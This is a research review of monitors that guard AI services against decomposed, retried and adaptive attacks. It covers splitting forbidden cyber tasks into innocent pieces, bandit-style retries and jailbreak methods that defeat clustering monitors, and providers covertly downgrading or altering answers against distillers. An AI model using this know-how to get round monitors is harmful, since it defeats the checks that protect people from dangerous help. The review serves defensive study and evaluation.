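The 91 tasks come from 500 artificial programming tasks in cybersecurity, which the researchers ran only in a closed test environment. They used nine to develop the procedure and screened the other 491. A task passed only if two commercial models refused it as a whole and a local model, a version of Qwen3.5 with its refusals removed, failed at it alone. The local model then wrote one request for each piece of the task. The protected service had to answer each request correctly in isolation, and the assembled answers had to pass a test of the complete task. Both commercial models refused all 491 tasks, and 262 tasks met every condition.

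To get matched benign requests, the researchers had AI models rewrite each request with a different, legitimate setting, organisation, and style. They kept a rewrite only if the service's answer to it passed the same tests as the answer to the attacker's request. They then kept only the 91 tasks in which every piece had at least ten such rewrites. They also assembled 1.5 million ordinary requests to measure false blocks among users whose requests are unrelated to the attacks. Most of these came from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations.

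The comparison of monitors used 21 set-aside tasks in 20 families of related tasks. In each round, the evaluator picked one request for each piece to be the attacker's and treated the others as ordinary users' requests. The choice rotated over 64 rounds so that a monitor couldn't succeed by recognising the wording of the original attack.

The table gives the results when the attacker tries each piece once. Attack success is per task, averaged over the families.

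| Monitor | Attack success | Matched requests refused | Other requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Judge model with a running summary of earlier requests | 97.6% | 0.64% | 0.14% |
| Word patterns in the current request | 94.6% | 1.32% | 0% |
| Judge model with descriptions of forbidden tasks | 94.4% | 1.38% | 0% |
| Nearest known piece, with a running tally | 93.9% | 1.42% | 0% |
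| Perfect list of pieces, with one tally for all users | 0% | 22.3% | 0% |
| Told who combines the answers | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Only the monitor with the running summary stopped any attacks while staying within both caps, and it stopped very few. Three others stopped slightly more by refusing more than 1% of matched requests. Four other monitors, not in the table, stopped no attacks.

The last two rows are the most informative. A monitor with a perfect list of pieces identifies the content of every request as well as possible. If it adds up the pieces across all users, it stops every attack but refuses more than a fifth of matched requests, because unrelated people often collectively complete a task that none of them is working on. If it keeps a separate tally for each linkable group, an attacker with fresh identities succeeds every time. The monitor that is given the identity of whoever combines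 the answers only has to refuse the last piece to the one party that has all the others. Its perfect score follows from its definition and isn't an experimental finding, but it shows that the missing information is about people, not the content of requests.

The result was similar on 11 families that the researchers had not used to train or calibrate the monitors. On these, the monitor with the running summary cut attack success to 2.5%, but did so by refusing 65% of matched requests. Even when the researchers chose each monitor's settings after seeing the results, the lowest attack success was 96.3% at a 1% false block rate and 60% at a 10% rate.

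### Evidence that clustering helps

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, report much better results for a monitor that also has to work across accounts. They first built an attack in which a weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, divided a hard hacking exercise among several copies of GPT-5.2. Each copy received a small task that looked like ordinary engineering, with no information about the rest. gpt-oss-120b solved none of the ten exercises alone, but 37% to 40% with the GPT-5.2 copies.

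In their defence, a standard monitor first gives each request a suspicion score. A second program then turns the request and its context into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The system compares the embedding with the centres of existing clusters, which is much faster than comparing it with every earlier request. It adds the request to the nearest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close. Once a cluster contains enough moderately suspicious requests, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together and decides whether they belong to one attack. About 99% of requests pass with almost no added delay.

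The researchers mixed the attacks into benign traffic, with 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, and compared the clustering monitor with the standard monitor alone.

| Benign conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Benign conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Clustering | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
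| 100 | Clustering | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Clustering | 85.0% | 4.30% |

Halving the number of false blocks for the same number of attacks caught is a real gain. The clustering monitor also caught attacks earlier.

Brown and colleagues then let six people attack successive versions of the monitor for two months. The attackers could see all of its scores and clusters, and they found that renaming files or changing vocabulary could scatter one attack over several clusters. The researchers therefore made the monitor check neighbouring clusters as well. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because people who find a promising jailbreak tend to try variants of it from one account after another.

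The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because they differ on exchangeability, that is, on whether innocent users send the same requests as an attacker. Brown and colleagues assume that the fragments of an attack carry traces of their common goal, such as the same target or the same unusual file, and that ordinary requests don't. This was largely true in their tests, where the benign traffic consisted of general programming and web tasks and nobody had an innocent reason to ask for the same pieces as the attacker. Sun and colleagues include many users who do, so a cluster contains both an attacker's fragments and harmless requests for the same thing, and nothing in the text of the requests distinguishes them.

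Their measures differ too. Brown and colleagues count an attack as caught if the monitor refuses any one harmful request, even if the attacker could do without the answer or ask again. A false block rate of 1.47% is about three times the 0.5% that Sun and colleagues allow for unrelated requests. In a test with 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 benign ones, that rate means refusing about 400 of the benign ones. Brown and colleagues say that their monitor helps but doesn't solve the problem, and that its advantage shrinks as benign traffic grows very large.

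Sun and colleagues included a version of this clustering design among their monitors, and it blocked nothing. To keep the cost down, they used a judge model with only 2 billion parameters, and after they removed a flaw in the data, it gave the same score to 2,529 of 2,533 requests. The result is little evidence against the original design, because any design that relies on a judge would fail if the judge couldn't tell requests apart. The three other monitors that used a language model as judge used the same small model, so the comparison probably understates what a provider could achieve with a current one. The limit itself is unaffected, because it already assumes perfect understanding.

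Bowen Sun, the lead author of the pessimistic paper, had published an optimistic one four months earlier. In that paper, *TwinGate*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an embedding model to place fragments of the same harmful task near one another even when their topics differ. Without any account data, the system caught more than 76% of decomposed harmful tasks, intervening on average between the second and third fragment, and refused fewer than 0.2% of benign requests. The benign traffic included decomposed harmless tasks, but their fragments were different from those of the harmful tasks. When the later paper tested a corrected version of TwinGate on matched requests, the system could still distinguish requests for the attackers' fragments from unrelated traffic (AUC 0.78), but not the attackers' own requests from other people's requests for the same fragments (AUC 0.50, the same as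 guessing).

### How far the assumptions hold

How much of this applies to a real service depends mostly on how often legitimate users ask for what attackers need, which neither side has measured. The matched requests in the benchmark are AI rewrites of the attackers' requests, so the number for each piece reflects how many rewrites passed the tests, not how many people would make such a request. The limit depends on the least requested piece of each task. If one piece has hardly any innocent use, *D* is small and a monitor can stop the task by refusing that piece to everyone, which affects few legitimate users. The researchers kept only tasks in which every piece had at least ten matched requests, and this removed the cases that would have been easiest to defend.

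The same goes for the assumption that tasks divide cleanly. Of the 491 tasks screened, 229 were excluded because the pieces or the assembled result didn't work. A better plan or a better local model may make it possible to decompose those tasks, and local models are improving. But many dangerous projects outside programming need judgement about how the parts fit together, and an attacker who lacks it may have to reveal the whole plan to get help.

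The results depend most on the assumption of exchangeability, which the benchmark mostly imposes. Because the evaluator rotates the attacker's role among the requests for a piece, any monitor must refuse the attacker and the ordinary users at about the same rate for that piece. That the tested monitors did so is therefore more a check on the set-up than a discovery about attackers. One test that does not depend on the rotation examined whether the monitors' scores could separate the original attack requests from the rewrites. At first, several monitors' scores could do so almost perfectly, but only because every rewrite opened with the same 162 characters. With that text removed, the scores did little better than chance. This shows that an attacker's request can look like an innocent one when a model has rewritten it for that purpose. It remains untested whether attackers' requests resemble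 those of actual engineers in wording, timing and order.

An attacker can, to some extent, make exchangeability true. If ordinary users mention their employer and their reasons, the attacker can invent both. Differences that are hard to imitate, such as a two-year history of related work on the same account, are more useful to a defender. They also distinguish groups rather than individual requests, which is why the loss in the favourable case falls from 17.5% to 0.8%.

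Services also differ in how many unconnected identities an attacker can obtain. The limit assumes that new identities are free, but accounts take money and effort to obtain. In practice, attackers also leave traces. Brown and colleagues cite a 2025 case in which attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about thirty targets and divided the work into small tasks that looked innocent. Anthropic later uncovered the operation by connecting evidence from separate sessions.

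Some assumptions matter less than they seem to. If different tasks share pieces, one refusal can disrupt several of them, but even when 80% of the pieces were shared, the refusal rate needed to stop every task fell only from 17.5% to 13.4%. The formula also assumes that the monitor knows the whole set of tasks when it chooses what to block. A monitor that adds up pieces as they arrive does worse, refusing 22.4% of matched requests on one set, compared with 17.1% for the best choice in hindsight.

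The most practical objection is that the refusal rate can be very low when measured across all legitimate requests. In one of the simulated traffic mixes, matched requests made up only 0.061% of legitimate requests, so the monitor with the perfect list and a single tally would stop every attack in the catalogue while refusing about one legitimate request in 6,400. Many providers would accept that, at least for the worst harms. But they would need a complete catalogue of dangerous tasks and a reliable way to recognise the pieces, which nobody has. The refusals would also all fall on the small group of people whose legitimate work resembles an attack, and they would lose about a quarter of their requests.

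## How an attacker learns from allowed and blocked requests

When the assistant refuses to give a number, a persistent treasure hunter asks again, in different words or from another account, and keeps track of what worked. Statisticians call the choice of what to try next a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler facing a row of slot machines that pay out at different, unknown rates. The gambler has to spend money on the other machines to find the best one.

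### Three ways of asking

Suppose the tourist office adds a monitor that reacts to how people present a question. It allows 10% of questions with no stated purpose, 30% from people who say they are writing a quiz, and 80% from people who say they are planning a visit. The player doesn't know these rates. The answer is the same however the question is presented, so the player only needs to find a way of asking that usually works.

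Thompson sampling is one method for finding it. For each option, the player keeps a range of plausible success rates, which at first runs evenly from 0 to 100%. Before each request, the player draws one rate at random from each range and uses the option with the highest draw. The result then shifts that option's range up or down. An option with a poor record seldom wins the draw, but one with few tries still can, because its range remains wide. Here is an invented run:

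| Attempt | Draw for bare question | Draw for quiz | Draw for visit | Option used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.48 | Bare | Blocked |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.71 | 0.55 | Quiz | Allowed |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.83 | Visit | Allowed |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.77 | 0.64 | Quiz | Blocked |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.81 | Visit | Allowed |
| 6 | 0.09 | 0.52 | 0.69 | Visit | Blocked |
| 7 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.57 | Quiz | Blocked |
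| 8 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.72 | Visit | Allowed |

The assistant has now allowed three of four visit questions, one of three quiz questions, and none of the bare questions. The chance that the player uses the visit story next has risen from about 33% to about 74%.

Upper confidence bound (UCB) methods score each option by its success rate so far plus a bonus for uncertainty, without random draws. In the common version UCB1, the bonus is √(2 ln *t* / *n*), where *t* is the total number of attempts and *n* is the number of attempts with that option. After the same eight attempts, the scores are 2.04 for the bare question, 1.77 for the visit and 1.51 for the quiz. UCB1 would therefore try another bare question, since a single refusal is weak evidence. As attempts accumulate, the success rates eventually outweigh the bonuses.

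Neither method requires the player to work out the monitor's rule, so the task is much easier than identifying one configuration among 1,024. The player may not even need to finish learning, since someone who used each allowed request to get a new number would have had all three after the fifth attempt. Learning which option is best is useful mainly to an attacker with many tasks.

### The retry formula

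If the service allows a request with probability *r*, and each attempt has an independent chance, it blocks all of *R* attempts with probability (1 − *r*)ᴿ. The attacker therefore gets the piece with probability 1 − (1 − *r*)ᴿ. The task needs every piece, so the probabilities multiply:

success rate per task = ∏ᵢ [1 − (1 − *r*ᵢ)ᴿ]

Sun and colleagues use this formula with *r*ᵢ as the rate for the best available way of asking for piece *i*, which a bandit learner approaches over time. For the three numbers in the treasure hunt it gives:

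| Attempts allowed per piece | Always the quiz story (*r* = 0.3) | Always the visit story (*r* = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 51% |
| 2 | 13% | 88% |
| 5 | 58% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 92% | almost 100% |

A monitor that blocks 70% of an attacker's requests is strong against a single attempt per piece. But a player who uses the quiz story and keeps retrying needs only ten requests on average to get all three numbers. As long as *r* is above zero for every piece, enough retries bring the success rate as close to 100% as the attacker likes.

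The formula's weak point is its assumption that attempts are independent. If a monitor always gives the same verdict on a request for the tram number, regardless of the player's wording or account, asking again doesn't help. Retries help when the verdict depends on chance or on something the attacker can change. The formula also assumes that earlier attempts don't affect how the service treats later ones. This is nearly true when the attacker uses a new identity for each attempt, but repeated attempts from one account may make the monitor stricter.

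A provider could make its monitor consistent, but innocent users retry too, and each of their refused retries is another false block. Sun and colleagues work out the effect. Suppose that stopping every task would mean refusing a share *d* of matched benign requests if everyone asked once. The monitor switches this protection on with probability *x* for a whole campaign, and then refuses all *R* attempts from everyone affected. For each original request, it refuses *R* × *d* × *x* requests on average, out of a total of 1 + (*R* − 1) × *d* × *x*. The false block rate is therefore

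*β* = *Rdx* / (1 + (*R* − 1)*dx*)

and the attacker succeeds with probability 1 − *x*. In the case most favourable to the provider, where the service recognises its ordinary users when they return, *d* is about 0.8%. A false block rate of 1% is then enough to stop every attacker who tries once. With two attempts per piece, the same 1% leaves the attacker a success rate of 37% per task, and with sixteen attempts 92%.

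This rise depends on counting refused requests. If the provider instead counts users who never get an answer, the formula no longer includes the number of retries, because a user refused sixteen times counts only once. A provider that cares more about how many people it turns away than how often it does so can therefore keep refusing retries.

### Learning and retrying in tests

Sun and colleagues simulated 3,072 settings in which the service's behaviour never changed. Attackers with a fixed profile (one way of presenting requests and using identities) had a median success rate of 47.2% per task, compared with 99.4% for attackers that learned through Thompson sampling, with one attempt per piece. An attacker who knew all the true rates in advance would have reached 99.8%, so further learning could have added almost nothing.

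Learning made much less difference against the monitors in the benchmark. An attacker learned from 2,048 verdicts, then used the resulting profile, unchanged, on unfamiliar tasks. The profile changed the success rate in only 4 of 720 comparisons, each time by less than one percentage point. An attacker with fresh identities already succeeded almost every time against most of these monitors. The jump from 47.2% to 99.4% therefore shows how much feedback helps when the options differ greatly, which may or may not be true of a real service.

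When the attacker could retry each blocked piece once, it succeeded on nearly all tasks against two of the monitors. Its success rate rose from 8.75% to 98.75% against the first, which looked for word patterns, and from zero to 98.88% against the second, which compared requests with a list of known pieces. With five attempts per piece, it reached 100% against both.

The same two monitors stopped only about 6% of attacks when the evaluator rotated the attacker's role among similar requests. They probably did so well on the first attempt here because the attacker began with the original wording. The second monitor's list included those exact requests, and the first monitor could exploit the standard opening that appeared in every rewrite but in none of the originals. The retry used a rewrite, so the test resembles trying a paraphrase against a blocklist for the first time. The monitors' near-total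 failure on the retry is therefore weaker evidence about monitors that don't depend on wording.

Attackers completed fewer tasks against the monitor that kept a running summary of earlier requests. On unfamiliar tasks with many matched benign requests, they completed 38% of tasks with one attempt per piece, 52% with two and 68% with five. But this monitor refused 16% of the matched benign requests, far above the 1% cap. Against every monitor that stayed within the caps, attackers completed at least 99% of these tasks with one attempt per piece and all of them with two.

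### Why only one side learns from a block

When the assistant refuses the question about the tram, the player learns for certain that this way of asking failed, which is exactly what the player wanted to know. The tourist office learns nothing comparable, because it already knew that its monitor had blocked the question. It needs to know whether the person asking was Anna, who holds the other two numbers, or Chris, who wants to go to the harbour, and it can't learn that from the refusal.

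A user's response to a block may not tell the service whether the block was correct, because attackers and ordinary users both rephrase and try again. Sun and colleagues show that if the two groups behave alike in everything the service can see, the history of blocks carries no information about which ones were correct. Each request therefore gives the attacker a labelled example, since they see whether it was allowed or blocked, while the defender collects examples without learning which decisions were right.

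The defender sometimes learns later whether it was right to allow or block a request. A blocked user may appeal with evidence of a legitimate project, or an attack may succeed and lead the defender to review its logs. This feedback arrives late and covers few requests. The attacker's search provides evidence sooner, because trying many small variations produces an unusual series of requests.

### The same contest over image classifiers

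Researchers first built monitors for such series of requests to protect image classifiers, programs that label what a picture shows. An attacker can often make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing it so slightly that a person sees no difference. An attacker who can't see the classifier's internals finds such a change by submitting thousands of nearly identical pictures and checking the label each one gets.

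In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) proposed detecting the series of pictures an attacker submits rather than the finished picture. Their monitor stores each account's recent pictures in a compressed form that places similar-looking pictures close together. It cancels the account if a new picture's average distance to the 50 nearest stored pictures is too small. They set the threshold so that it would flag 0.1% of ordinary pictures. The attacks still succeeded every time, but the attacker would have lost an account at each detection. One attack needed 14,720 pictures on average and triggered the monitor 288 times, and another triggered it 6,377 times.

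Chen and colleagues also attacked their own monitor by disguising each picture, for example by changing its brightness, so that successive pictures looked less alike. These attacks still triggered at least 100 detections on average. The remaining weakness was that an attacker could spread the pictures over many accounts. *Blacklight* (2020) addressed this by comparing each picture with those from all users. It rejected similar pictures instead of banning accounts, and none of the attacks in its tests succeeded.

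Three years later, in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) defeated both Blacklight and the 2019 monitor, along with two others. A rejection means that the new picture was too close to an earlier one, so an attacker can use a few rejections to estimate how far apart pictures have to be. The attack then keeps its pictures just beyond that distance as it searches. For every combination of monitor and data set, at least one attack succeeded 99% or 100% of the time. One attack that had always failed against Blacklight now succeeded 99% of the time, using about 1,540 requests, compared with about 900 without a monitor.

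Stricter settings didn't solve the problem. When Feng and colleagues raised Blacklight's similarity threshold, its false block rate rose from 0.2% to 0.9%, yet every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time because the attacker could measure the new threshold too. Running two monitors together also failed, because the attacker could treat the pair as a single monitor. The earlier disguises had failed because they changed pictures by arbitrary amounts, which either left the pictures too similar or spoiled the search.

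Adapted attacks have also beaten stateful monitors on language models. Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, tested a monitor based on the clustering design of Brown and colleagues. It cut the success rates of two automated jailbreak methods from 77% and 80% of tasks to 0% and 9%, but adapted attacks then reached up to 100%. The monitor also refused 3.5% of ordinary requests, ten times as many as the stateless classifier. Researchers are still looking for signals that are harder to disguise than similarity between requests. For instance, *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) adds a test of how an image classifier's answers change over a series of requests.

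### When both sides adapt

All of these monitors followed a fixed rule while the attacker learned. Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Adaptive Arms Race* that any fixed defence is exploitable because it gives the attacker an unchanging problem, which a learning program can solve by trial and error. They model the contest as an "Adversarial Markov Game", in which attacker and defender take turns and both can learn.

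Their defender adjusts how close a picture must be to a known attack before the service treats it as part of one. The service then returns a wrong label and no rejection. For one attack on a common set of small pictures, the results per task were as follows:

| Attack | Defence | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 100% |
| Standard | Fixed | 7% |
| Learning | Fixed | 85% |
| Learning | Trained beforehand, then fixed | 2% |
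| Learning | Learning at the same time | 1–23% |

The defence that learned had little effect on ordinary users, lowering the classifier's accuracy by less than half a percentage point. A second attack did better against the trained defence, succeeding 30% of the time. In general, the side that had last trained against a fixed opponent had the advantage, though the swings became smaller over successive rounds.

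During training, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues rewarded the defender for intercepting attack pictures and penalised it for intercepting ordinary ones. This requires labels showing which pictures are attacks. A provider can create them by attacking its own service, but live traffic is unlabelled. If real attackers behave differently from the practice ones, what the defender learned in training may not work against them.

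### When learning fails

If *r* is zero for even one necessary piece, the product in the retry formula is zero, so the attacker fails no matter how many options they try or what they learn from them. As with a single attempt, the burden on other users depends on how many of them want that piece.

Learning also fails when attempts are scarce. A player who picks one of the three ways of asking at random, and gets one attempt per number, succeeds 6.4% of the time. Knowing the best option would raise this to 51%, but the player has too few attempts to find it. Sun and colleagues give a formula for how many observations guarantee accurate estimates. With three pieces and three options for each, an attacker who wants to be 95% sure that every estimate is within ten percentage points needs 295 observations per option. This is a worst case, and a learner can come to favour the right option much sooner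 when the differences are large, as in the eight-attempt run. Still, a service that bans accounts after a few refusals may end the search early if new accounts are hard to get.

Sun and colleagues' theory covers only a finite list of options, but natural language has no finite list of phrasings. That helps an attacker if many phrasings work, but if very few do, the attacker could spend a long time comparing phrasings that all fail.

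Finally, the defence can change before the attacker has learned anything useful. Suppose the tourist office shuffled its three rates among the three stories before every request. Past results would no longer help a player choose a story, and each request would pass with the average probability of 40%. For a player with one attempt per number, success would fall from 51% with the best story to 6.4%. With five attempts per number, it would still be 78%, because shuffling doesn't remove the benefit of retrying.

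Random refusals are also vulnerable to retries. In an example from Sun and colleagues, a service refuses 10% of requests at random, and an attacker who needs eight answers gets all of them 43% of the time. By the retry formula, retrying each refused request once would raise that to 92%. The service would also refuse 10% of legitimate users' requests.

### Defences that update

Updating the defence in response to attacks is a more promising kind of change. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) found that Llama Guard, an open guardrail model from Meta, blocked as few as 12% of jailbreaks of a kind missing from its training. AdaptiveGuard's own guardrail flags inputs that look unfamiliar and trains on them, and it blocked every attack after a median of two updates. *GuardrailAgent* (2026), which builds up a knowledge base from feedback, detected 93.9% of attacks across more than ten families. Adapting to known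 families of attack is useful, but it is an easier test than defending against an attacker who responds to each update.

*Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that protects an AI agent without retraining the model. After each task, a judge model reads the complete record of what the agent did. If the judge finds that the agent acted harmfully, the system writes a general rule describing the warning signs and the right response, then adds it to a library, merging it with similar rules. When a new request arrives, the system adds the most relevant rules to the agent's instructions.

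Two automated jailbreak methods then attacked the agent, revising their prompts after each response, up to a fixed limit on requests. The table gives the share of harmful tasks on which they succeeded when the agent ran on DeepSeek V4 Flash.

| Attack | No defence | Best fixed defence | Self-evolving defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 98.0% | 79.7% | 17.8% |
| X-Teaming | 50.0% | 35.2% | 7.8% |

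The gains were smaller for models that were already harder to attack. With Kimi K3, for example, X-Teaming succeeded on 13.9% of tasks against the best fixed defence and 10.5% against the self-evolving one. On most tests of legitimate work, the agent did about as well as before or better, but its score on one set of harmless tasks fell from 67.3% to 63.1%.

This is good evidence that updating helps against attackers who adapt. But the system learns only from attacks that succeed, so an attack has to get through before it can write a rule. Le and colleagues also cite research in which attackers planted false experience in the memory of self-improving agents, and a defence that learns from its users' requests may be vulnerable to the same attack.

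The method depends above all on the judge. A judge can recognise a jailbreak because the harmful result appears in the record, and this gives the defender a label that a block alone doesn't provide. Decomposition, in which an attacker splits a harmful task into harmless questions, leaves no such result in the record. If the agent answers one harmless question about a tram, the judge flags nothing, so the system has no failure to base a rule on.

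## Hidden, delayed and altered responses

The tourist office's assistant could also give the treasure hunter a wrong tram number instead of refusing. The treasure hunter wouldn't notice until the lock stayed shut, and even then wouldn't know which of the three numbers was wrong. But the assistant can't tell the treasure hunter from Chris, so Chris would also get the wrong number and wouldn't reach the harbour.

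A provider can deny an attacker useful feedback in four ways. It can reveal less about its decisions, for instance by making all refusals alike. It can also delay acting on a violation, serve a weaker model without saying so, or alter its answers to make them less useful as training data.

| Method | What the attacker no longer sees | What the provider gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Saying less | Why the service refused, or how the model reasoned | The same information for legitimate users |
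| Acting later | Which request led to the ban | All the answers the attacker collects before the ban |
| Weaker model without notice | That the service has reacted at all | The trust of customers, who can't be sure which model they are paying for |
| Altered answers | Which answers are fit to train on | Some quality for everyone who gets altered answers |

### Bans that come late

Suppose an account sends 1,000 requests a day, and one of them reveals to the provider that the account belongs to an attacker. An immediate ban lets the attacker look for the cause among the last few requests. If the provider instead bans such accounts in batches every two weeks, the cause could be any of up to 14,000 requests, which is as much as 13.8 bits of uncertainty. The attacker also learns more slowly, because there are only 26 rounds of bans a year.

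An attacker with many accounts can partly overcome delayed bans by comparing the accounts that were banned with those that survived. If every account that asked for written-out reasoning is banned and all the others remain, the attacker can infer that those requests probably triggered the bans, despite the delay.

A provider that waits to ban an account lets it collect up to 14,000 more answers. That may be tolerable when the attacker needs millions of answers to train a model. But waiting is a poor choice against someone who wants help with one dangerous task, because they will have finished long before the ban.

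In return, the provider has time to find the attacker's other accounts and see what they are for. It would learn much less if it banned every account on sight. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes a campaign by MiniMax, a Chinese AI company. Anthropic discovered the campaign while it was still running, so it could follow it from data collection to the launch of the model MiniMax was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

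### A weaker model without notice

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it tried a hidden downgrade for requests about building frontier language models. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but less well. Anthropic wrote in the original system card, its safety report on the model, that these safeguards would "not be visible to the user" (quoted in Willison, 2026). It could weaken the answers by changing the prompt, by shifting the model's internal activity in a chosen direction, or by adding a small set of specially trained weights. For risky requests in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation attempts, the service openly switched to an older model.

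*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that the measure would affect about 0.03% of traffic. The measure infuriated AI researchers. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called it "secret sabotage", and Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, objected to losing access "in an under the table fashion". The day after the release, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make the measure visible. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that flagged requests would fall back to Claude Opus 4.8 with a notice, and that the API would give a reason for each refusal.

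Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) describes what customers see, including in cases of suspected distillation. The apps send the request to the latest Opus model and show a notice naming that model. The API returns the usual labelled refusal. Constellation Research quotes a further promise by Anthropic to label each response with the model that wrote it.

These disclosures concern switches between models, but a provider can also alter responses in other ways. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai et al., 2026) cites a leak of Claude Code's source code that exposed two measures against distillation. One silently inserts descriptions of nonexistent tools into the model's instructions, presumably to spoil the sessions as training data. The other summarises the reasoning the model writes between tool calls.

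### The agencies' advice

NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026), a joint advisory the three US agencies issued in September, accuses six Chinese companies of copying American models on a large scale. It advises US providers that suspect distillation to secretly make subtle changes to their models' responses, so that distillers gain less from them.

SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists the alterations the agencies have in mind: shallower reasoning, a different but correct line of reasoning, and variations in style. The agencies want providers to disclose these changes to safety researchers and outside evaluators, but not to the suspected distiller, who could then find a way around them.

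According to the NSA, CISA and the FBI, distillers already look for such countermeasures. They run "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks" on the answers they receive, and their systems automatically switch to another route when a provider blocks one. Keeping a countermeasure secret therefore protects the provider only until the distiller's checks detect it.

### How many answers reveal a change

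A distiller can check whether a service is altering its responses by mixing in questions with known answers and counting the correct responses. If the normal service answers 80% of them correctly and the altered service 75%, a single batch from the normal service can still score low by chance, so the distiller has to decide in advance what score counts as suspicious.

With 420 questions, the normal service averages 336 correct answers and the altered service averages 315. If the distiller flags the service as altered whenever it scores 322 or less, they will wrongly flag the normal service about 5% of the time (the false-alarm rate) and correctly flag the altered service about 80% of the time (the test's power).

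For other rates, the number of graded answers needed is roughly

*n* = [(1.645 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)]²

where *p*₀ is the normal share of correct answers and *p*₁ the altered share. The constants 1.645 and 0.842 come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5% false-alarm rate and the 80% power. Starting from 80%, the formula gives:

| Correct answers after the alteration | Graded answers needed |
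|---|---|
| 79% | about 10,000 |
| 78% | about 2,500 |
| 75% | about 420 |
| 70% | about 110 |
| 60% | about 30 |

The more harm an alteration does, the sooner an attacker can detect it. Halving the harm means the attacker needs about four times as many graded answers to detect it, but even 10,000 answers are a small fraction of a campaign of millions of exchanges.

Several things can make the test harder. The distiller has to know the normal rate. Measuring it at the same time through a second account the provider doesn't suspect takes about 860 answers from each account. The provider may recognise the test questions and answer them normally. It may also alter only one answer in five, which reduces an average drop of five percentage points to one but leaves four fifths of the training data unaltered.

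The distiller has advantages too. They can test with questions that a strong model answers correctly much more often than a weak one. If the normal model gets 80% of them right and the substitute only 40%, ten questions are enough to tell the two apart. A distiller who finds an alteration can also discard everything collected since the last clean test, so the provider spoils only the data gathered between two tests.

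### The same test in customers' hands

Honest customers also have reasons to check which model they are getting. A company that serves somebody else's model can save money by running a compressed copy, and may not tell anyone. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a way to detect such changes without using questions with known answers. The customer sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then compares the two sets of responses.

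Their test measures how similar the responses are to one another. If both sets come from the same model, a response from the service should resemble a response from the trusted copy about as much as it resembles another response from the service. The measure, called maximum mean discrepancy, is

MMD² = *S*(service, service) + *S*(copy, copy) − 2 × *S*(service, copy)

where *S* is the average similarity between two responses drawn from the sources in brackets. It is zero if the sources are identical, and the customer checks whether the measured value is larger than chance would explain. With an average of ten samples per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against a range of changes to the model. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven of them gave responses that differed from those of the weights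 Meta had released.

A distiller could also use this test. It compares whole texts, so it can detect a change of style that a count of correct answers would miss.

Later work found the test easier to fool. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), the service sent only some requests to a compressed copy of a large Llama model. When a fifth of the responses came from the copy, the test flagged a substitution about 5% of the time, no more often than it would have with no substitution. A compressed copy differs only slightly from the original, so a much weaker model would probably be easier to detect. The test also raised false alarms when two services ran the same model on different software.

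Customers of a closed model can't compare released weights to see whether it has changed. In April 2026, users who felt that Claude had become worse swapped anecdotes, benchmarks and prompts to find out what had changed, according to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026). A spokesperson denied that Anthropic degrades its models to cope with demand, Fortune (2026) reports. A secret downgrade aimed at distillers is easier for them to discover than for an honest customer who is hit by mistake, because a distiller with thousands of accounts can compare an old account with a new one, while the customer may have only one.

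### Answers that make poor training data

Lower accuracy reveals that responses have been altered, so an alteration would ideally keep the answers good and spoil only their value for training. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) proposed a method with this aim for models that show their reasoning. The paper calls such a model the teacher and the distiller's model the student.

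At each step of a text, the teacher usually has several plausible tokens to choose from. Antidistillation sampling favours those that would do the most harm to a student trained on them. The provider doesn't know the student, so it uses a small model of its own as a stand-in, the proxy. Each token's chance of being chosen is proportional to

exp(log *p* / *τ* + *λΔ*)

where *p* is the probability that the teacher gives the token, *τ* is the usual setting for randomness, *Δ* estimates how much harm training on the token would do to the proxy, and *λ* controls how strongly this counts. Suppose the teacher gives one token a probability of 60% and another 30%, with *τ* = 1. If *λΔ* is 1 for the second token and 0 for all others, the second token's chance rises to 54% and the first token's falls to 40%.

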